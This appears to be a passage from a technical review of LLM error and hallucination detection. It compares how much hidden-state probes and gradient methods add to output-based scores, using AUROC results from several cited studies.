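One way to look for information in hidden states that the output doesn't contain is to compare right and wrong answers with the same stated confidence. A more general way is to train a classifier on all the available output information and measure the hidden states' added value, which is how much including them improves the classifier. Most studies report only standalone value, which is how well a probe on the hidden states does by itself, usually compared with a single score such as perplexity.

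A hidden-state probe can detect errors well on its own without adding anything to the output scores. Suppose an answer's probability and its agreement with other samples are independent signals, and each detects errors with an AUROC of 76. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best combination of the two signals reaches 84. A probe that recovers both signals from the hidden states also reaches 84, eight points above either score alone, but adding it to the combination does not improve detection.

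Hidden states and output scores inevitably share some information, because the model computes its token probabilities from the final hidden state. For some answers, probes also rely on the answer's own text, which an output-based classifier can use too. When Luo and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the question's key words to these answers, the probe's predictions stayed the same. The predictions also barely changed when the model processed the answers without any question.

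### Probes against single scores

Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from several positions in a response. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for these probes and for the best of four logit scores (the mean or minimum, taken over all tokens or only those in the exact answer).

| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
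|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best logit score | 75 | 59 | 71 | 79 | 61 | 89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 76 | 82 | 72 | 77 | 80 | 72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 71 | 82 | 74 | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 85 | 92 | 92 | 83 | 93 | 95 |

The probe at the exact answer beat the best logit score in all six tests, by 4 to 33 points. The probe at the end of the question matched the best logit score on TriviaQA with Mistral, even though the model hadn't yet written an answer for it to check. Presumably the probe had learned which questions the model tends to get wrong.

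The probes' advantage mostly disappeared on new datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 50, but they rarely exceeded the AUROC of the minimum logit of the exact answer, which requires no training. They also reversed any probe AUROC below 50, which favored the probes. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

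Another of their experiments suggests that hidden states contain information that agreement between samples doesn't capture. They drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, in some cases by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The largest gains partly result from how they grouped the questions. In one group, at least half the samples for each question gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote was bound to fail.

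*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradients instead of hidden states. The method follows each question with a fixed reply such as "Sure" and computes how a small change to the weights in each layer would alter that reply's probability. It compares these gradients with the average gradients for questions the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small transformer then uses the similarities to predict whether the model's real answer is wrong.

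The table shows the range of AUROCs on TriviaQA across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | No | 52–57 |
| Perplexity | No | 57–63 |
| Agreement among 5 responses | No | 61–68 |
| Probe on the last layer | Yes | 69–77 |
| MSP | No | 73–79 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 responses | No | 74–81 |
| Grad Detect | Yes | 81–86 |

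Kamat and colleagues report that their method beat the single-pass scores by 0.05 to 0.29 AUROC, but the figures in their table give a lead of 0.07 to 0.31. The lead over MSP, the strongest of those scores, was only 0.07 or 0.08. They also write that the hidden-state probe beat all the output scores, but in the table it is below MSP for every model.

The comparison favours Grad Detect in other ways. It was trained on labelled data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while the output scores had no training. Its figures are also the best result for each model. The paper describes splitting the data into a reference half and a training half, but not how test questions were set aside. Because the gradients come from a fixed reply, Grad Detect would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same score, so it may mainly predict which questions are hard.

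Training helps a detector use information that simple output scores discard. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trained a small network on the 20 highest log-probabilities at every token, in order. The network's F1 score was 67, compared with 43 for a logistic regression trained on summary statistics from the same model's log-probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports an AUROC of 87 on TriviaQA for a detector trained on hidden states and attention, compared with 64 for untrained entropy. That 23-point gap reflects both internal access and training.

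The test data can also contain clues unrelated to the model. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined four collections that put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A simple measure of text similarity scored between 69 and 98 on these collections without using any model's internal states.

### Combining the output information first

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured how much hidden states add to output scores, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the models read the name and description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. A response counted as wrong if it included an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other task, the models answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

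The researchers divided the output information, together with the prompt, into five blocks.

| Block | Identifier task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the answer | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Confidence and sampling | Token scores, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Scores for the four letters, agreement between samples |
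| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

They trained a logistic regression on each block to predict errors, then trained another to combine the five resulting scores. This combination was the baseline. To add hidden states, they trained a probe on a layer 70% of the way up the model and gave its score to the combining model as a sixth input. The added value is

Δ = AUROC(output + hidden states) − AUROC(output)

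No prompt had responses in both the training and test data. The table gives AUROCs in percent, and gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 98.89 | 94.38 | 99.05 | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.28) |
| Llama, identifiers | 97.12 | 91.48 | 97.52 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.75) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 81.98 | 82.92 | 84.87 | 2.9 (1.9 to 3.9) |
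| Llama, multiple choice | 74.65 | 79.16 | 80.61 | 6.0 (4.5 to 7.5) |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 76.89 | 79.16 | 80.75 | 3.9 (2.6 to 5.2) |

Hidden states added something in every case. But they added least on the identifier task, where they did best alone.

### Why the gain was so small on identifiers

Qwen's identifier baseline had an AUROC of 98.89, so hidden states could add at most 1.11 points. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, an independent signal with an AUROC of 76 would raise a baseline from 82 to 88, but from 98.9 to only 99.2.

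The baseline was this high because the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 98.26. An invented identifier is always marked wrong and could appear in responses to different prompts, so a classifier that had seen it in training could recognise it in the test. A real identifier counts as right even if it doesn't fit the description. The near-zero gain is therefore weak evidence about factual errors in general.

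Li, Ma and Wang tried to keep any identifier from appearing in both training and test data, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of Qwen's records into a single group. So they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn, counting only the identifiers in that set. The baseline fell to 80.9, and hidden states added 2.9 points, the same gain as on multiple choice.

The gains also look more alike as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC. Hidden states closed 14% of that gap on identifiers for both models. On multiple choice, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama when Llama's baseline included its full response.

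### How the baseline changes the answer

Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 6.0 to 3.9 points when the baseline included the full response. Llama typically wrote several hundred characters of explanation, which the original baseline ignored. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, so including its full response made almost no difference.

Removing the block with token scores and sampling had a much larger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 82.0 to 56.8, and the gain from hidden states rose from 2.9 to 25.7 points, but the combined detector's score fell from 84.9 to 82.5. A study with a weak baseline could therefore report a large gain from hidden states even though its combined detector is worse.

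Even the full baseline could have been stronger. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the block with token scores and sampling reached 82.6 alone, slightly better than all five blocks combined. Hidden states added 2.3 points over that block. The baseline also left out SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, and it represented text by counts of words and character sequences rather than by meaning. Better output detectors might shrink the gain further.

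A better probe could add more, since the main experiment used one layer and a linear classifier. Other classifiers trained on the same Qwen states didn't do better on multiple choice, where their gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. On identifiers, rewriting each one as a statement that it exists and running a probe on that statement raised the probe's own AUROC from 94.4 to 97.8, but raised its added value only from 0.16 to 0.43 points.

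Both models are small and all the questions concern cybersecurity, so the exact gains may not apply elsewhere. The comparison between baselines is more likely to generalise because it follows from how added value works.

Hidden states should add most when there is little output to read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on 412 responses from a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. None of the responses had stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. Surface features predicted the correctness of the eventual answer with an AUROC of 51.5, and hidden states added 24.3 points. Much of that information was available before the response began, since later states added only 4.9 points to a baseline that included the hidden state from the end of the prompt. Just 45 of the answers were wrong, so these estimates are imprecise.

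### Confidence stored after the answer

Hidden states can contain information that token probabilities lack, but that information may not be about whether an answer is true. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden state at the line break after an answer, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. That state explained 38% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%.

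The state also influences the rating. When the researchers replaced the state with one from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence in an answer it had previously rated highly. Replacing the state at the next token had no such effect. The model therefore appears to form an evaluation as soon as the answer ends, before it is asked for a rating, and to retrieve it later.

But stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 71, compared with 75 for the average token log-probability. So explaining more of the variation in stated confidence doesn't necessarily mean detecting more errors. Kumaran's separate study of multiple-choice questions also suggested this.

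Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Among wrong answers, the hidden state at the line break predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 95.8, against 71.5 for the best combination of other signals. But Gemma's verdict was "correct" for 68% of its wrong answers, so even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would catch only about a third of the errors.

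One of their tests did concern truth, namely whether Gemma's revisions of 856 wrong answers would be right. Predictions from the hidden state reached an AUROC of 61.4, while predictions from the combined output signals did no better than chance. This is modest evidence that the hidden state contains information about correctness that the output signals lack.

### When a probe is worth using

If scores follow the same normal distributions as before, raising AUROC from 82.0 to 84.9 lets a detector that wrongly flags 10% of right answers catch about 57% of errors instead of about 50%. That gain can be useful, but whether it justifies a probe depends on what the operator already has.

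Probes usually need labelled answers, but an operator who has them can also train an output-based detector. Labels don't guarantee a useful probe. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, two trained probes reached AUROCs of about 91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, with the same number of labelled examples, every detector, trained or untrained, scored between 43 and 57.

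Outsiders can't access a closed model's hidden states, so they can only probe an open model that reads the answer, as in the cross-model method for repeated errors. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this approach on RAGTruth, where its probe had an F1 score of 0.76, slightly below an existing detector's 0.79. The probe's score was only about 0.40 on two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of responses. Each probe works with only one open model, layer and numerical precision.

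Hidden states are most attractive as a replacement for repeated sampling, because they take less computation. In Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice test, hidden states plus the answer and prompt reached 82.5 for Qwen without token scores or extra samples. The complete output baseline reached 82.0 using six responses per question. On a model with 3 billion parameters, Grad Detect took 92 milliseconds per question, compared with 450 for semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, and 47 for MSP.

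A probe trained on one model may work on a closely related one. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a detector on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to judge a 4-billion-parameter version's answers to TriviaQA. It scored 86, compared with 89 for a detector trained for the larger model. Moving a probe to a new task is riskier, because Orgad and colleagues' probes rarely beat a plain logit score on unfamiliar datasets. An operator would need to label some answers from the new task to check whether the probe still adds anything to the output score.
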